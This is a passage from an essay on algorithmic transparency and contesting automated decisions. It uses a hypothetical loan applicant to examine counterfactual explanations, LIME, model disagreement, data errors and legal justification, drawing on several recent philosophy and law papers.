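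Zerilli and colleagues knew of nobody who had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people, but other philosophers have since done so. Engineers can inspect a program, run it again on different inputs and rewrite it, but they can't do this with a judge's brain. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people, after an automatic system had repeatedly pushed its nose down. An explanation from the intentional stance would be that the system "believed" the nose was too high. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the system relied on a single sensor, which was giving false readings. People also choose how an algorithm works, so they are responsible for its design, while nobody is responsible for the design of the brain. This is a strong case for telling engineers and investigators more about algorithms than anyone could tell them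 about a judge, but it doesn't show that applicants need longer letters.

The same philosophers argue that some models' decisions have no reasons behind them to report. A network may classify a picture as showing a dog based on a complicated product of pixel values that corresponds to no human concept. If so, an explanation that the network detected a tail would be made up.

Zerilli (2022) responds to such worries in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* by arguing that an explanation need not match the system's inner workings. An explanation that is framed in terms of reasons and tracks what the system does is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified. For example, if we treat a chess computer as a player that knows the rules and wants to win, we can narrow its 20 or 30 legal moves down to a few likely ones and judge whether the move it made was good. Tracking what the system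 does is a harder requirement to meet than it may seem. Ana's Shapley values would not meet it, because they don't show what the lender would do if her debt ratio were 35. An explanation card would, but only within its stated limits.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people may be as opaque as AI but argues that human opacity is less dangerous. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, so we know roughly how they go wrong. AI systems change quickly, and developers build them from different data for different purposes, so their hidden processes may lead to decisions that no person would make. Hill's examples range from a system that discriminates in new ways that are harder to detect to, at the extreme, one that destroys humanity while carrying out its instructions.

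Hill offers no measurements, and human prejudice may be less predictable than Hill suggests. But models do make mistakes that no human reader would make, such as the one that recognised atheists by the word "Posting" in message headers. The argument supports scrutinising algorithms more closely than people. Someone who can examine thousands of outputs is best placed to do this, because a single strange decision can look ordinary to the person who receives it.

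### Three meanings of a correct decision

Recourse helps Ana get a different decision next time, on the assumption that the lender was right to refuse her, whereas contestation lets her challenge the refusal as possibly wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what evidence should persuade decision-makers, by their own standards, to reverse a decision.

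Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The lender's aim is to lend to people who will repay, so the normatively correct decision d* is simply

d* = y

Nobody knows y when she applies. The lender can at best know the probability p(x) that someone with her features x will repay, and it chooses a threshold τ according to how much risk it accepts. The epistemically correct decision, which is the right one given those features, is

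d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

In fact the lender doesn't know p either. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and a record of her features, x̃, that may contain errors. Its actual decision is

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from d*, the correct decision given all the facts, and epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x), the correct decision given only the person's known features x. Suppose a loan applicant has heavy debts but will repay because she is about to win the lottery. Refusing her is normatively incorrect, but it is epistemically correct because the win can't be predicted from her features.

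These definitions are useful because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender that wants reliable borrowers has a reason to correct its mistakes about who is reliable. But Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the definitions don't cover objections to the standard itself. An applicant who thinks the threshold is too cautious, or that the records reflect past discrimination, needs a moral or legal argument.

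### Why an odd explanation is weak evidence

People often judge an explanation against a rule of thumb, such as that similar applicants should get the same decision, that a higher income should never count against someone, or that certain facts should be enough for approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the rule is sound and the explanation conflicts with it, then under certain conditions the model makes an error in the applicant's case or a similar one, so the decision about the applicant may still be correct.

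A counterfactual can conflict with the rule that similar people should get the same decision. Suppose two people apply to Ana's lender, each with an income of 45 and one missed payment. The one with a debt ratio of 40 scores 620 and gets the loan. The other has a ratio of 41, which triggers the joint penalty, so she scores 588 and the lender refuses her. She would learn from a counterfactual that one percentage point made the difference, and she might reasonably say that it shouldn't. If she is right, the lender has misjudged one of them, but its mistake may have been approving the other applicant rather than refusing her.

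Explanations from LIME, which imitates a model with a simple formula near one case, can conflict with the rule that a change should push the score in a sensible direction. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a large decision tree on the records of 1,000 German borrowers. The tree rejected one applicant's request for 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved a request for 1,382, and LIME also indicated that asking for more helped. This is absurd, but it doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid. The tree's accuracy is a better reason to distrust it than either explanation, because it was right on 68 per cent of new cases, while approving everyone would have been right about 70 per cent of the time.

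A model's estimate can move in the wrong direction while its decisions are still correct. In a hypothetical example, x is the applicant's true chance of repaying, the approval threshold is 0.5, and the model's estimate is 2x if x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. For an applicant at 0.6, the estimate is 0.8, and it falls as x rises. LIME would reveal this error in direction. Yet the model correctly approves this applicant and everyone else between 0.5 and 0.7.

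Anchors, the if-then rules that nearly always lead to the same output, can conflict with a belief about which facts should be enough for a decision. An anchor might show that a model refuses people who want a long loan and have little in their current account, while an applicant believes that anyone with large savings deserves such a loan. Freiesleben and colleagues again conclude that the conflict reveals only an error somewhere nearby. But if the applicant has large savings herself, and her rule is correct for everyone it covers, then the model was wrong to refuse her. Their counterexample concerns someone her rule doesn't cover. In practice, few such rules hold without exception, since large debts can outweigh large savings.

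### Equally good models that disagree

Equally good models can treat the same applicant differently, sometimes only because training started from different random numbers. Suppose Ana's lender replaces its rule with a complex model, trains 100 versions by the same process, and finds that 70 refuse her and 30 approve her. If refusal is epistemically correct, 30 of the models are wrong about her, and if approval is correct, 70 are. At least 30 per cent are therefore wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general version:

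P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ the smaller of P(d̂ = 1) and P(d̂ = 0)

The probabilities refer to a model drawn at random from those that the process could produce. A small sample of models tends to understate the disagreement. Suppose the process is equally likely to produce a model that approves the applicant and one that refuses her, so the true figure is 50 per cent. If a lender trains only two models, they will agree half the time and the lender will report zero. It will report 50 per cent the rest of the time, so its estimate will average 25 per cent.

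Freiesleben and colleagues include such disagreement among the evidence that can justify a reversal, but it seems too weak for that. The 30 per cent is the chance that a randomly chosen model gets Ana wrong, but the lender's model is one of the 70 that refused her, and all 70 are right if refusal is correct. Agreement among the models would not prove much either, since all 100 could have learned the same error from the same data.

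Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. A 70 to 30 split among the models is a good reason for a person to look at Ana's file, but not to give her the loan. The lender would also have to draw the models without reference to her data, because otherwise it could pick ones that agreed with each other.

### Wrong data

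Suppose Ana's credit file still lists a loan she has repaid, and her true debt ratio is 30. Her correct score is 620, so the lender should have approved her. From the nearest counterfactual, she would learn that a ratio of 30 would have been enough. If she took this as advice, she would try to reduce a debt she doesn't have.

Ana might notice that her ratio is already 30 and realise that the lender has made a mistake. Huang and Grote describe a similar case in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because of an error in her debt-to-income ratio. They point out that nothing guarantees Aisha will receive the counterfactual that exposes the error. Ana's lender could just as truthfully tell her that an income of 65 would have been enough, which would not help her find the mistake. As with the clerk's typing error, showing applicants their records is a much simpler way to reveal such mistakes.

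Finding an error doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. If the repaid loan had been smaller and Ana's true ratio were 35, she would score 610 and the lender would still refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to have "what-if" access, so that they can enter a limited number of alternative inputs and see the model's results. Ana could enter her true ratio and see that she qualifies. If she can also prove the figure, she has the strongest of their grounds for reversal, because the lender can uphold its refusal only by questioning its own model.

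Huang and Grote also want decision subjects to be able to ask the model several questions of their choice. An organisation that chooses the counterfactuals can leave out the embarrassing ones. For example, a hiring model might reject a black woman and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. To find this out, she has to ask about both characteristics together. With n characteristics there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check, which is 3 for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

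In such a case, a counterfactual can be enough to contest the decision, because it shows that the outcome depended on something the employer is not allowed to consider. Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside moral and legal grounds like this one, so their criticism of counterfactuals does not apply here.

Letting applicants ask unlimited questions would allow someone to copy the model or infer private information about other people. But applicants who can ask only a few need to know which questions are worth asking. Huang and Grote therefore adopt Vredenburgh's idea of caseworkers, who would know the model, the law and previous complaints. They admit that employing caseworkers would be expensive, and do not say how much cost is tolerable.

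### Facts that the model left out

A decision that is right given the data in the file can also be wrong given everything that someone could have found out. Suppose Ana's lender requires a repayment chance above 90 per cent, and people with her recorded features repay 85 per cent of the time. Refusing her is then epistemically correct. But a computer failure at her bank caused her missed payment, and people with the same features and that excuse repay 95 per cent of the time. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence, because adding it changes which decision is correct. They appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should take account of all the available evidence.

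They also offer a proof that, with ideal models, using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. If this number is a count of mistakes, the result holds in general only when the decision threshold is 50 per cent. Suppose a lender requires a 90 per cent chance of repayment and has 200 applicants, each with a 92 per cent chance according to their files. New evidence then shows that 100 of them have a 99 per cent chance and the other 100 an 85 per cent chance.

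| | Without the new evidence | With the new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 200 | 100 |
| Approved applicants who default | 16 | 1 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 0 | 85 |
| Mistakes in total | 16 | 86 |

The lender is still better off. A threshold of 90 per cent makes sense if a default costs the lender nine times as much as refusing a good borrower. If each good borrower refused counts as 1 and each default as 9, the lender's losses fall from 144 (16 defaults) to 94 (one default and 85 good borrowers refused). More evidence therefore improves decisions by the lender's own standard, but it can leave more people wrongly refused. The right to submit evidence still helps individual applicants, because they will normally submit only what favours them.

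Ana's lender is unlikely to know how often people repay after a failure at their bank. She will have to persuade a loan officer that the failure matters, and the officer will need the authority to depart from the score. A student accused of cheating because of a detection program's output has an easier case. She can produce dated drafts and handwritten notes, which may clear her completely even if nobody can explain the output. Freiesleben and colleagues say that decision-makers have most reason to listen to the person when the model predicts poorly or its prediction for that person is uncertain.

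They accept that supplying this evidence could be costly and could expose trade secrets. They reply that if an organisation cannot give people what they need to contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate those decisions. They also say that EU data protection law arguably gives people rights to this evidence already, although no court has yet interpreted the law as giving people a right to learn how far other models disagree.

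### Justification in place of explanation

A person who asks why a lender refused her a loan may want to know whether it was entitled to refuse, rather than how its model calculated her score. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that lenders owe consumers a justification, and that technical explanations are a poor substitute for one. Górski uses an old distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is what supports it. We expect a judge to set out the facts and the law and show how the ruling follows from them, not to report which neurons fired as she reached it.

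Technical explanations also confuse people without training in machine learning. In research Górski describes, lawyers received passages in which an explanation method had marked the fragments that mattered most to a model. They were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and did not know what to make of the markings. A model's overall weights can also mislead people about individual decisions. Income may count for half of the score in general, but one applicant's credit history may decide her case.

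Górski compares a credit score to the testimony of an expert witness. A Polish court usually follows the expert but is not bound to, and it cannot justify its ruling merely by citing the expert's conclusion. Similarly, a bank should not be able to justify a refusal merely by citing a score. It should explain which kinds of data it used, why they are relevant to lending, how it built the applicant's profile and how the profile affected the decision. It should relate this explanation to the facts of the applicant's case, the law and the bank's own terms. A supervisor should be able to check the same argument.

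A sound justification can hide an unsound reason, as when a plausible letter about debts conceals a refusal based on a postcode. Górski's comparison with judges does not remove this danger, because evidence that judges rationalise their decisions first made human explanations look unreliable. Someone therefore still has to check the model for grounds that no letter would mention, and that person needs the technical explanations that Górski would leave out of letters to consumers.

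Judges' reasons are useful despite this because an appeal court can overturn a ruling if its stated reasons fail, whatever really moved the judge. A lender's justification would protect Ana in the same way only if the lender were bound by it. Suppose the lender writes that it refused her because she had a debt ratio of 45 and a missed payment, a combination its policy penalises. She can reply that the ratio includes a loan that no longer exists, and the lender must then reconsider her application using a ratio of 30. If the lender could instead keep the refusal and cite some other factor in the model, disproving its stated reason would not help her.
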